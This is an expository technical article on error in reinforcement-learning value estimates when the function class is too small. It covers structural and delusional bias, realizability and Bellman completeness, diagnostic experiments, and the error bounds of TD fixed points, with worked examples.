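# Value estimation in reinforcement learning when the model class is too small: structural bias, delusional bias and misspecification

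## Value estimates, model classes and the error that more data does not remove

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions, without being told which action is right. Most of the methods relevant here estimate how much reward each action will bring in the long run, then pick the action with the highest estimate. In problems of realistic size, the estimates come from a function with limited flexibility, typically a neural network or a weighted sum of features. More experience reduces some of the error in these estimates, but part of it remains however long the agent learns.

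### States, actions and Q-values

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps away counts as 8.1, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

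A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The Q-value of an action under π is the expected discounted reward from taking that action now and following π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

Everything after the first reward is itself a discounted Q-value, so the sum folds up into the Bellman equation:

Q^π(s, a) = E[r + γ Q^π(s′, π(s′))]

The right-hand side is defined for any function f, not only for the true Q^π. The Bellman operator T^π takes f and returns a new function, (T^π f)(s, a) = E[r + γ f(s′, π(s′))]. A backup is an update based on this operator that moves a value estimate toward the reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. Q^π is the only function that T^π leaves unchanged, and repeated backups lead to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, as Jiang and Xie (2025) explain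 in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, so at γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the error below one per cent of its starting value.

The operator for finding the best policy, rather than evaluating a given one, replaces the policy's action at s′ with the action that has the largest value under f: (T f)(s, a) = E[r + γ max_a′ f(s′, a′)]. The only function this operator leaves unchanged is Q∗, the Q-function of an optimal policy. An agent that knew Q∗ could act optimally by being greedy, which means taking the action with the largest value in each state.

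An agent usually does not know P or R, and sees only single transitions: it was in s, took a, received r and arrived in s′. Q-learning uses each transition for a small backup,

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is a step size. Suppose the current estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best estimate at the next state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 4.6. Note that the target itself contains an estimate. If the 10 is wrong, the 4.6 inherits part of the mistake.

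Q-learning converges to Q∗ if it uses a table with a separate entry for every state and action, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step sizes shrink suitably.

### From tables to a model class

A table with one value per state quickly becomes too large to store. In the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) point out that there are far more possible camera images than atoms in the universe. Even if the table fit in memory, an agent with a camera would almost never see the same image twice, so an entry learned for one image would be of no use for the next. The agent therefore needs to generalize from similar states.

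The remedy is a function approximator: a formula f_θ(s, a) with adjustable parameters θ, usually far fewer of them than there are states. In a linear approximator, f_θ(s, a) is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, with θ as the weights. In a neural network, θ is the set of connection weights. The model class is the set of all functions that the chosen architecture or feature set can represent, whatever its parameters:

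F = {f_θ : θ ∈ Θ}

Training can only pick a function from the model class F. A table is the special case with one parameter for each state–action pair, so its model class contains every possible Q-function.

Q-learning carries over with one change. The bracketed error now adjusts the parameters rather than a table entry:

θ ← θ + α[r + γ max_a′ f_θ(s′, a′) − f_θ(s, a)] ∇_θ f_θ(s, a)

The gradient ∇_θ f_θ(s, a) gives the direction in parameter space that raises the estimate at (s, a) fastest. Since many states share the same parameters, a step in that direction also changes the estimates elsewhere. This sharing allows the model to generalize, but it also removes the convergence guarantee of the tabular case. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists the assumption that tabular convergence transfers to neural networks as a practical pitfall.

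A limited F restricts behaviour as well as values. Each f_θ has its own greedy policy, and Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, write the set of them as

G(Θ) = {π_θ : π_θ(s) = argmax_a f_θ(s, a), θ ∈ Θ}.

The admissible policies are those that act greedily on some function in the model class F. The max in a backup is not restricted to these policies, so backed-up values can depend on a combination of action choices that no single admissible policy can make. The resulting error is called delusional bias.

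### Two states that look the same

A two-state example shows an error that more data cannot remove. An agent reaches one of two states, and the episode ends there with a reward of 0 in the first state or 10 in the second, so the true values are 0 and 10. The two states have identical features, so every function in the model class assigns them the same number w, which cannot be correct for both.

If the agent visits both states equally often and fits w by averaging the rewards it receives, the average tends to 5. Single rewards have a standard deviation of 5, so the standard error of the average after n samples is 5/√n, which is 0.5 at 100 samples and 0.005 at a million. After a million samples, w is very close to 5, but it is still wrong by about 5 in each state. If the agent instead visits the state that pays 0 nine times as often as the other, the average tends to 1.

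| | Equal visits | Nine to one |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with unlimited data | 5 | 1 |
| Standard error, 100 samples | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Standard error, 10,000 samples | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Standard error, 1,000,000 samples | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Remaining error where the reward is 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Remaining error where the reward is 10 | 5 | 9 |

The rewards and features are the same in both columns. The bias depends on where the data come from, whereas in a tabular value function each entry would converge to its own true value however rarely the agent visited that state.

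The error can also reduce the reward the agent earns. Suppose the agent has a second action that gives a reward of 3 in either state and ends the episode. The best policy takes the 3 in the first state and declines it in the second, which earns 6.5 on average if the two states occur equally often. That policy is not admissible, because with merged features the agent can only follow the two deterministic policies, out of four, that act the same way in both states. With an estimate of 5, the agent always declines and earns 5 on average. With an estimate of 1, learned from the lopsided data, it always takes the 3.

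Researchers call states "aliased" when the features do not distinguish them. A related problem arises when a learned environment model omits relevant state variables. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares this to omitted-variable bias in regression, because the resulting policy is biased at any sample size. The data may not reveal aliasing. A single state that paid 0 or 10 at random would produce the same observations as two aliased states that always paid 0 and 10, and an estimate of 5 would be correct for the single state. Sutton and Barto, using rewards of 0 and 2, argue that even infinite data cannot determine whether there is one random state or two deterministic ones if the states are observed only through their features.

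The same effect appears at a larger scale in their random walk over 1,000 states, which gives a reward of −1 for leaving at the left end and +1 for leaving at the right. The model class has ten parameters, one for each block of 100 neighbouring states. After 100,000 episodes, the learned values form a staircase across a true value function that is nearly a straight line. Walks start in the middle, so in the leftmost block the agent visits state 100 more than three times as often as state 1. The estimate for the whole block is therefore closer to the higher value of state 100.

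### Three parts of the total error

The error of a learned value function has three sources. Sampling error comes from finite data and shrinks as the data grow. Approximation error is the distance between the true values and the best function in the model class. The third source is the algorithm itself, which may return a function other than the best one in its class even with unlimited data.

Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári (2023), in *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation*, put the three into one inequality. With v for the true values of a fixed policy and v̂ for the learned ones, it reads

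‖v̂ − v‖ ≤ α_n × (min over f in F of ‖f − v‖) + ε_n.

The double bars stand for an overall measure of error across states, such as the largest error or a weighted root mean square. The term ε_n is the sampling error after n samples, and the minimum is the approximation error. The multiplier α_n, called the approximation factor, covers the third part and is unrelated to the step size α. A factor of 1 means that the algorithm finds the best function in the class once sampling error is gone, while a factor of 3 would allow an error three times the approximation error. A factor of 1 is attainable in ordinary linear regression but often not in reinforcement learning.

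Suppose that the two merged states matter equally, so we measure error as the root mean square with equal weights. The best shared value is 5, which is off by 5 in each state, so the approximation error is 5. The agent that learned from nine-to-one data ends up at w = 1, with errors of 1 and 9 and a root mean square error of √((1 + 81)/2) ≈ 6.4. Of this, 5 is due to the model class and the other 1.4 comes from fitting the wrong mixture of states. The approximation factor is 6.4/5 = 1.28.

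The "best" function in the class is therefore undefined until the designer chooses how much weight to give each state's error. A table doesn't require this choice because every entry can be right at once. But when there are fewer parameters than states, as Sutton and Barto note, making one state's estimate more accurate generally makes others less accurate. If the designer weighted the two merged states nine to one, w = 1 would be the best function and the third part of the error would be zero.

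Backups, like a mismatch of weights, can make a method miss the best function. On the 1,000-state walk, with the same ten blocks and the same policy, fitting the total reward that followed each visit produces values close to the best staircase function. Temporal-difference learning, which backs up from the estimate at the next state as Q-learning does, ends up visibly further from the true values.

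Structural bias is the error that remains even with unlimited data because of the model class and how the algorithm uses it. It includes the approximation error and the error the algorithm adds to it. Changing the algorithm or the data can remove the added error but not the approximation error.

### Realizability, completeness and misspecification

Theorists mostly start from assumptions that rule out structural bias. The basic one is realizability, which requires the true value function to lie in the model class F. This means Q^π ∈ F for evaluating a policy and Q∗ ∈ F for finding the best one. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls realizability the universally adopted assumption in work that approximates models or value functions. It rarely holds in practice, and Amortila and colleagues add that the size of the violation is largely unknown.

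Under realizability the approximation error is zero, so in most of statistics enough data would remove the remaining error. Realizability may not be enough for an algorithm that learns by backups, because it fits a sequence of targets computed from its own previous estimates instead of fitting the true values directly. The class has to be able to represent those targets too. It can if it satisfies Bellman completeness, which means that the backup of every function in the class is also in the class.

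T^π f ∈ F for every f ∈ F

A class can be realizable without being closed under the Bellman backup, as an example with two states and one parameter shows. State x always leads to state y, and y always leads back to itself. There is one action and every reward is zero, so the true values are zero. The class contains the functions that assign w to x and 2w to y, for any number w. It is realizable because w = 0 gives the true values. The function with w = 1 has values (1, 2). Since both states lead to y, backing it up with γ = 0.9 gives each state the value 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The result, (1.8, 1.8), is not in the class because y's value is not twice x's.

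Fitted-Q evaluation computes the backed-up targets, picks the member of F that fits them best by least squares, and repeats. With x and y weighted equally, the best fit to (1.8, 1.8) is w = 1.08. Each further round multiplies w by 1.08, so after a hundred rounds it is about 2,200, even though the true value is zero and F can represent it exactly. This calculation has no sampling error, and it shows that fitted-Q evaluation can diverge even with infinite data, exact minimization and a one-parameter linear class that contains the true answer. Jiang and Xie trace this result to John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy in 1996. But the same iteration shrinks to zero if γ is below 5/6, or if γ = 0.9 and nearly all the weight is on y, where a long run of the process would spend its time.

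Completeness rules this out because every regression in the sequence then has a correct answer inside the class, so the fits can follow exact backups if the data cover the relevant states. Completeness is usually a stronger condition than realizability. For a finite class it implies realizability, because repeated backups converge to Q^π without leaving F. But it does not imply that the class contains the value function of every policy. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, for linear classes, completeness under the max operator and realizability for all policies can each hold without the other.

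Adding functions to a class can break completeness. In the example, the class containing only the function with w = 0 is complete, because the backup of zero is zero. Adding the function with w = 1 breaks completeness, and expanding the class to a full table restores it. In ordinary regression, a richer class can only bring the best fit closer to the target. With backups, every new function adds a target that the class must represent, which is why *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) describes completeness as a very hard condition to meet.

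Misspecification is the failure of realizability, completeness or another modelling assumption, and its size usually goes by the letter ε. The letter hides some variety. One version measures how far the true values are from the class:

min over f in F of ‖f − Q^π‖

Another, the inherent Bellman error, takes the worst case over all backups that could come up:

max over f in F of (min over g in F of ‖g − T^π f‖)

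If both measures take the largest error across states, the merged states score 5 on each. The pair x and y scores 0 on the first measure. On the second, the error is 0.6 for the function with w = 1 and grows in proportion to w, so it has no finite bound unless w is capped. A small ε on the first measure is therefore no evidence of a small ε on the second.

Recent work often assumes less than a worst-case bound. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), which studies agents penalized for straying from a reference policy, bounds the gap only for the backups the algorithm performs during learning, though still at every state and action. This is weaker than a bound for every function in the class, and probably more realistic, but it makes ε depend on a particular run of a particular algorithm. Under either definition, a positive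 ε leaves a term in the guarantees that more data does not shrink. In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026), for instance, each further episode adds an amount proportional to the inherent Bellman error to the bound on total reward lost.

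## Telling a limit of the model class from a shortage of data

When an agent's value estimates are wrong, its designer has to choose between collecting more experience and changing the model class or the algorithm. A single training run rarely shows which is needed, because sampling error and structural bias can produce the same wrong estimate. The two kinds of error behave differently when the designer adds data, removes the backups or runs the learned policy.

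### More data for the same class

The designer first adds data while keeping the architecture and algorithm fixed. A hundred times as many transitions should cut the sampling error to about a tenth. If the total error keeps falling at that rate, the agent was short of data. If it levels off, the remaining error is structural, provided the extra transitions reach the states that matter and training converges on each dataset.

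A designer who knows the transition probabilities and rewards can simulate unlimited data by computing exact expected backups for all states and actions. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (Fu, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to compare three versions of fitted Q-iteration (FQI), which alternates backups with least-squares fits as fitted-Q evaluation does, but takes the max over actions. Exact-FQI computes the backups exactly, while Sampled-FQI estimates them from sampled transitions. Replay-FQI samples from a replay buffer of past transitions and closely resembles the deep Q-network (DQN), the version of Q-learning that learned to play many Atari games. If Exact-FQI and Sampled-FQI use the same network and weighting, any difference between their results is due to sampling.

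The test bed had eight environments small enough to compute Q∗: four grid mazes, a cliff walk, a pendulum, a car on a hill and a random graph. The networks had two hidden layers, with 4 to 256 units in each. More samples gave faster learning and better final policies, so sampling error mattered. But large networks still beat small ones despite overfitting more, because the small networks' bias did more harm than the overfitting.

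### Fitting the true values directly

If more data does not reduce the error, the class may be too small, or the algorithm may fail to find the best function in it. To distinguish these cases, the designer can fit the class to the true Q-values by ordinary regression, without backups. The remaining error is the approximation error for the chosen weighting of states. If it is about as large as the trained agent's error, only a different class can help. If it is much smaller, the class contains a much better function that the algorithm fails to find.

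Fitting the class directly to the true values gives opposite results in the earlier examples. With the two merged states, whose true values are 0 and 10, the fit still has an error of 5 in each state, so the error comes from the class. With the states x and y, whose values the class ties together as w and 2w, the fit gives w = 0 with no error, but fitted-Q evaluation diverges with the same class.

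Fu and colleagues compared the largest error of Exact-FQI with that of a direct fit to Q∗, and often found a significant gap between the two for small networks. They suggest this is because a network trained by backups has to represent every function on the way to the solution, which is the difference between completeness and realizability. Expressive networks largely avoided the problem. Outright divergence occurred in only 0.9% of the experiments. Training a neural network directly on the true values may not find the best function it can represent, so the remaining error is only an upper limit on the approximation error.

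### Predicted value against actual return

A designer who cannot compute Q∗ can still check f by running the agent. The agent's prediction for a start state s₀ is max_a f(s₀, a). The designer averages this prediction over start states and compares it with the greedy policy's average discounted return over many episodes. If f were equal to Q∗, the two averages would agree up to the noise in the episodes, so a clear gap in either direction shows that the values are wrong.

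Noise is one of several possible causes of a prediction that is too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and their estimates are independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the max averages 0.5 even though neither estimate is biased. Repeating the comparison with more data helps identify the cause, because more data should shrink a gap caused by such noise but not a structural one.

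Agreement between predicted and actual returns proves much less. In the merged-state example with equal visits, the agent predicts a return of 5 and earns 5 on average, but its value estimates for both states are wrong and the best policy would earn more.

An agent can also earn a low return when its values are good. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that the performance of agents trained on a fixed dataset was often limited by how they derived a policy from their values and by how well that policy generalized to new states. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the best two actions have nearly equal values, even unbiased noise can change which one the agent picks.

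### One factor at a time, and the deadly triad

Once an error looks structural, the designer can vary the parts of the algorithm separately. Sutton and Barto used the name "deadly triad" for three parts that can make values diverge when they occur together: function approximation, bootstrapping (using the agent's own estimates in the targets) and off-policy learning. Off-policy data come from different behaviour than the policy being evaluated, so the agent may rarely correct the estimates it bootstraps from. The values of the pair x and y diverge under equal weights because all three parts are then present. Weights that match a long run of the process remove the off-policy part.

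van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, tested how often this happens in practice. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each, which comes to 57,456 runs. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Any estimate beyond 100 was certainly wrong, and they called this soft divergence. It needs no knowledge of the true values, but it catches only gross errors, since realistic values in these games are far below 100.

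No run diverged without bound. Estimates often shot past a million and then came back down to plausible sizes. Plain Q-learning exceeded the limit in 61% of runs. Two changes to the target reduced this. One takes the next state's value from a separate copy of the network that changes only occasionally. The other, double Q-learning, picks the action with one network and evaluates it with another, which counters the upward bias of the max. For plain Q-learning, the other factors had these effects:

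| Factor changed | Runs with values beyond 100 | Runs with values beyond 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps of real reward before bootstrapping | 1 step: 94% | 10 steps: 21% |
| Network size | small: 53% | larger: 67% |
| Choice of past transitions | uniform: 52% | strongly prioritized: 77% |

Prioritized replay favours transitions with a large temporal-difference (TD) error, the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, which makes the data more off-policy. The result for network size contradicted the researchers' hypothesis. It also seems to conflict with Fu and colleagues' finding that large networks are easier to train, but the two studies measured different things. Fu and colleagues measured the error of the final solution in Exact-FQI, which has no sampling error. The Atari runs used sampled data, and the count included temporary spikes. With double Q-learning, the count was about 10% of runs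 and varied little with network size. In both studies, larger networks earned more reward.

Agents with impossible value estimates usually played poorly, but in some Q-learning runs the agent played reasonably well despite estimates around 1,000, probably because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

Changing one factor at a time can mislead, because a factor's effect can depend on the settings of the others. In the Replay-FQI experiments of Fu and colleagues, going from 16 to 64 units per layer raised the normalized return from 0.18 to 0.23 when the fit used no special weighting. Weighting the fit by how often the current policy visits each state and action raised the smaller network's return to 0.45. The larger network reached 0.39 with the same weighting, but these are averages over five random seeds, so the difference between the two networks may be noise.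 A designer who had tested only network size would still have missed the larger gain from weighting. A sweep of the discount factor also changes one factor at a time, and it is relevant to delusional bias.

### Do the findings of 2018 and 2019 hold up?

Later experiments support the claim that a small network's own targets harm its learning. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Preston Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained value networks between 256 and 4,096 units wide on simulated robots. (Justin Fu led the 2019 work.) Increasing the batch size lowered the TD error on the training data at every width, but on held-out transitions the error of the narrow networks levelled off or rose.

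To find the cause, they trained a second "passive" network alongside the main one. It learned to match the main network's targets but never supplied targets itself. When the main network was narrow, the passive network had a high held-out error whatever its own width. When the main network was 2,048 units wide, passive networks of 512 or 1,024 units could match its targets quite well. The high error therefore came mostly from the targets rather than from a lack of capacity to fit them. This agrees with the gap found in 2019 between Exact-FQI and a direct fit, but the evidence is weaker because TD error does not measure how accurate the values are.

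The 2019 finding that expressive networks largely solve the problem has held up less well on long tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) kept the network fixed and increased the data from one million to one billion transitions on four hard simulated robot tasks. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and performance often levelled off far below full success. They then tried one method with networks up to 35 times larger, reaching 591 million parameters, but it still did not solve all the tasks.

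They also checked that the data were not the cause of the failure. The same methods solved versions of the tasks with fewer objects, using data from the same scripted policy. Methods that shortened the chain of backups did much better with networks of the original size, so network size cannot have been the main limit.

They hypothesized that small errors in the targets add up over a long chain of backups. They tested this on a "combination lock", a row of states in which the right action moves the agent one state forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. One version of DQN bootstrapped after every step and another after 64 steps. Both had to represent the same optimal Q-function, but the 64-step version needed 1/64 as many successive backups. As the row grew from 256 to 4,096 states, the one-step version's performance fell faster, and its Q-values had large errors. In the error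 inequality, both versions had the same approximation error, so the rest of the error came from the algorithm. The eight environments from 2019 were probably too small to show this effect.

Chen and colleagues describe another way values can become inflated. In a typical DQN, all actions share the same state features, and each action has its own output. When a reward raises the value of an action in one state, it also raises the value of that action in the similar state that follows. The max then tends to pick the same action again, so its inflated value enters the target. In the Atari game Alien, Chen and colleagues counted how often the best action at the next state was the one the agent had just taken. With 18 actions and 32 transitions per batch, chance would give fewer than two matches, and the counts were consistently higher. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because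 repeating an action is often the right move in such a game.

They also found that heavy reuse of the same data can make a few network parameters disproportionately large, and they relate this to the network losing its ability to learn. If the error levels off as data grow, a designer should therefore rule out this kind of training failure before blaming the model class.

### Why a low Bellman error proves little

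The Bellman error at a state and action is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, f(s, a) − (T^π f)(s, a). The Bellman error is an unreliable measure of accuracy because it can be small when the error in value is large, even though it is zero everywhere only for the true values and does not require knowing them.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent must choose between two doors. The first door leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the second leads to a room that gives 0.5 at every step forever. The rooms are worth 100 and 50. Opening a door gives no reward, so the doors are worth 99 and 49.5. One learned function assigns 110 to the second room and 108.9 to its door, and is correct everywhere else. Another function is correct for both rooms but assigns 98 to the first door.

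| | Second room valued at 110 | First door valued at 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Bellman error | 0.6 | 1 |
| Largest value error | 60 | 1 |
| Return of the greedy policy | 49.5 | 99 |

The first function has the lower Bellman error, and its greedy policy earns half as much. The reason is that the backup contains nearly the same mistake as the estimate. For the overvalued room it gives 0.5 + 0.99 × 110 = 109.4, so an error of 60 almost cancels. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, write the general relation in terms of the value error Δ = f − Q^π:

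Bellman error(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[Δ(s′, a′)]

In the Bellman error, value errors in successive states cancel if they have the same sign and add up if they have opposite signs. At γ = 0.99, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is provably compatible with an average value error anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

When data are missing, a value function can have no Bellman error on the dataset and still be wrong. Suppose all rewards are zero and the dataset contains a single transition, from one state to another. At γ = 0.99, a function that assigns 99 to the first state and 100 to the second has no Bellman error on this dataset, although both true values are zero. The dataset has no transition out of the second state that would correct its value.

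The same thing happened on standard simulated robots. Fujimoto and colleagues compared fitted-Q evaluation with a method that minimizes the Bellman error directly, and estimated the true values by running the target policy. The value errors below are fractions of the average true value. To collect the noisy data, they used a version of the policy that took a random action half the time, and added further noise to its actions.

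| Robot and data | Direct method: Bellman error | Direct method: value error | Fitted-Q: Bellman error | Fitted-Q: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, on-policy | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noisy | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, on-policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noisy | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On noisy Humanoid data, fitted-Q evaluation had a Bellman error thousands of times larger but was about six times more accurate. The networks were flexible enough to reach a low Bellman error, so a small model class does not explain the result. For a single algorithm with on-policy data, Bellman error and value error were still strongly correlated, so Bellman error can help track one method's progress even though it cannot rank different methods. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*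 (2026) treats the weakness of this measure as well known.

A low Bellman error also does not guarantee a good policy. Geist, Piot and Pietquin (2016), in *Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?*, generated 100 random decision processes with 30 states each and searched for policies either by maximizing the average value or by minimizing the Bellman error. They computed all gradients exactly, so there was no sampling error. Minimizing the Bellman error worked as well as maximizing value only when the weights on the states matched how often an optimal policy visits them. As the mismatch grew, minimizing the Bellman error eventually brought no improvement over the starting policy, even though it still achieved a lower Bellman error than maximizing value did. Maximizing value was insensitive to the mismatch. The need for matching weights is a serious restriction, because nobody knows in advance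 how often an optimal policy visits each state.

In a random environment, the designer usually cannot measure the Bellman error directly. Each transition gives only a TD error, and van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, explain that squaring it adds the variance of the target, a variance that depends on the value function being tested. Suppose a state leads with equal probability to one of two others, which give rewards of 0 and 10 and end the episode. At γ = 0.9 the true values of the three states are 4.5, 0 and 10. Their mean squared TD error over all transitions is about 10.1, but the wrong values 4.5, 2 and 8 have a lower error of about 5.6. Selecting the values with the lower error would therefore reject the true ones, even with unlimited data.

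### When nobody knows the true values

Exact backups and direct fits to Q∗ require a known environment, so the clearest evidence comes from small problems. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) used a bandit setting, where each action brings a reward and there is no next state, so the squared reward error measures accuracy directly. Its conclusions may change in longer problems, where only the TD error is available.

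With a simulator, the designer can at least estimate the values of the current policy by running it. *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) compares its estimates with rollouts of 1,000 steps and describes the results as rough diagnostics. The cut-off hardly matters at γ = 0.99, because a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by less than 0.00005. The larger limitation is that rollouts measure the current policy's Q^π and not Q∗, so they cannot show how much reward a better policy would earn.

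Without a simulator, the designer can only compare candidate functions on held-out data. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) tries to select the candidate whose average start-state value is closest to the policy's true return, but that candidate may have errors that cancel across states. Van der Laan and colleagues test each candidate Q_i against every other candidate Q_j by averaging, over held-out transitions, the TD error of Q_i multiplied by Q_i − Q_j. If Q_j is close to the truth, this average reveals the error of Q_i, and because the TD error is not squared, its noise averages out. The method subtracts a penalty that depends on the size of Q_i − Q_j, then selects the candidate whose largest score against any Q_j is smallest. Its guarantee is relative to the best candidate on the list, which may itself be poor.

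Candidates from one small class can share a bias that the comparison does not detect. In the merged-state example, every candidate gives both states the same value, so Q_i − Q_j is also the same in both. For the estimate 5, the TD errors are +5 and −5 in equal numbers, so their average weighted by this difference is zero against every rival, and the estimate passes even though it is wrong by 5 in each state. A candidate from a richer class could expose the error, but only if the logged data include a feature that distinguishes the two states.

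## Choosing what to fit when evaluating a fixed policy

Policy evaluation means estimating the values of a given policy π. The backup T^π contains no max, so delusional bias cannot arise, but structural bias remains. The standard methods all converge to the same values with a table, but with a limited model class they can disagree widely on the same unlimited data, because each method minimizes a different kind of error.

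### The projected Bellman equation

The true values v satisfy v = T^π v. A limited class often contains no function that satisfies this equation, because the backup of f falls outside F. Fitted-Q evaluation therefore replaces each backup with the member of F closest to it. Closeness depends on a distribution μ that sets the weight of each state, or of each state–action pair: ‖f‖_μ is the square root of the μ-weighted average of f². Let Π stand for this replacement, called a projection. If the repeated fits settle down, they settle on a function with

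f = Π T^π f.

This is the projected Bellman equation, and its solution is called the temporal-difference (TD) fixed point.

For a linear class, f(s) = φ(s)·θ, where φ(s) is the list of features. A least-squares fit leaves an error that averages to zero when multiplied by any feature, so the equation becomes

E[φ(s)(r + γφ(s′)·θ − φ(s)·θ)] = 0, with s drawn from μ.

Collecting the terms in θ gives a linear system Aθ = b, with A = E[φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ] and b = E[φ(s)r]. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) estimates A and b from transitions and solves the system directly.

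For the best fit f in the class, the value error Δ = f − v averages to zero when multiplied by any feature of the current state s. The TD fixed point instead makes the Bellman error, Δ(s) − γE[Δ(s′)], average to zero when multiplied by any of these features. Even if Δ(s) meets this condition, Δ(s′) may not, so the best fit is usually not the TD fixed point. If the true values lie in the class, Δ = 0 satisfies both conditions.

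### Two states and one parameter

In the earlier example, state x leads to y, y leads back to itself, and the features 1 and 2 force their values to be w and 2w. With zero rewards, both backups equal 2γw. An equally weighted least-squares fit multiplies each target by its feature, adds the results and divides by the sum of the squared features:

w_new = (1 × 2γw + 2 × 2γw)/(1² + 2²) = 6γw/5

The parameter therefore grows without limit when γ > 5/6, although w = 0 gives the exact values. If y has a share p of the weight, the multiplier becomes 2γ(1 + p)/(1 + 3p). It falls below 1 when p exceeds 2/3 at γ = 0.9, or 0.96 at γ = 0.99.

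With zero rewards, the iteration fails, but the equation w = 6γw/5 still has the correct solution w = 0, which LSTD finds for every γ other than 5/6. According to *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015), the computation per LSTD step grows with the square of the number of parameters. For gradient-TD methods, which also have a convergence guarantee, it grows only linearly.

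With nonzero rewards, the TD fixed point can itself be a poor estimate, and computing it better does not help. *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point* (Scherrer, 2010) adds rewards to the same two states so that the class can no longer represent the true values. Suppose γ = 0.9, x gives no reward and y gives a reward of 1 at every step. The true values are 9 and 10, and the best fit with equal weight on both states is w = 5.8. The TD fixed point solves w = 1.08w + 0.4, which gives w = −5. It therefore assigns the states values of −5 and −10, even though no reward is negative. Fitted-Q evaluation started at w = 0 moves to 0.4, then 0.832, and keeps growing. As γ approaches 5/6, the ratio of the fixed point's error to that of the best fit grows without bound.

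### Why on-policy data keep the fixed point close

The stationary distribution of a policy gives the long-run share of time the policy spends in each state. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (1997) that TD learning with a linear class converges if the states come from an actual trajectory of the policy, so that μ is the stationary distribution.

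The proof depends on measuring the projection and the backup with the same weights. A projection never increases the distance between two functions. A backup replaces the difference g between two functions with γE[g(s′)]. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and s′ has the stationary distribution if s does, so averaging over the next state cannot increase ‖g‖_μ. One round of backup and projection therefore multiplies distances by at most γ. Under equal weights, averaging can increase the norm. For x and y, it turns a function that is 0 at x and 1 at y into one that is 1 at both states, which has a larger norm.

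The same facts limit the error of the fixed point v̂. The difference v̂ − v splits into Πv − v and v̂ − Πv. These are perpendicular under the weights μ, so their squares add. Since v̂ = ΠT^π v̂ and Πv = ΠT^π v, the second part is at most γ‖v̂ − v‖:

‖v̂ − v‖² ≤ ‖Πv − v‖² + γ²‖v̂ − v‖²

‖v̂ − v‖ ≤ ‖Πv − v‖/√(1 − γ²)

The approximation factor, the error divided by the best fit's error, is therefore at most about 7.1 when γ = 0.99. Scherrer credits this bound to Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. A simpler argument adds the lengths instead of their squares and gives a bound of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the same γ.

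The shorter conference version, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, gives a factor of (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) for the TD(λ) family of methods. The target uses one real reward before bootstrapping at λ = 0, all the real rewards at λ = 1, and an average over different numbers of real rewards in between. At γ = 0.99, the factor falls from 100 at λ = 0 to 10.9 at λ = 0.9 and 1 at λ = 1.

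Such a guarantee nearly requires on-policy data. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that, given a stationary distribution and any different sampling distribution, one-step TD diverges for some chain with that stationary distribution and some linear class. They also built a nonlinear class for which TD diverges even on on-policy data, though they called it somewhat contrived.

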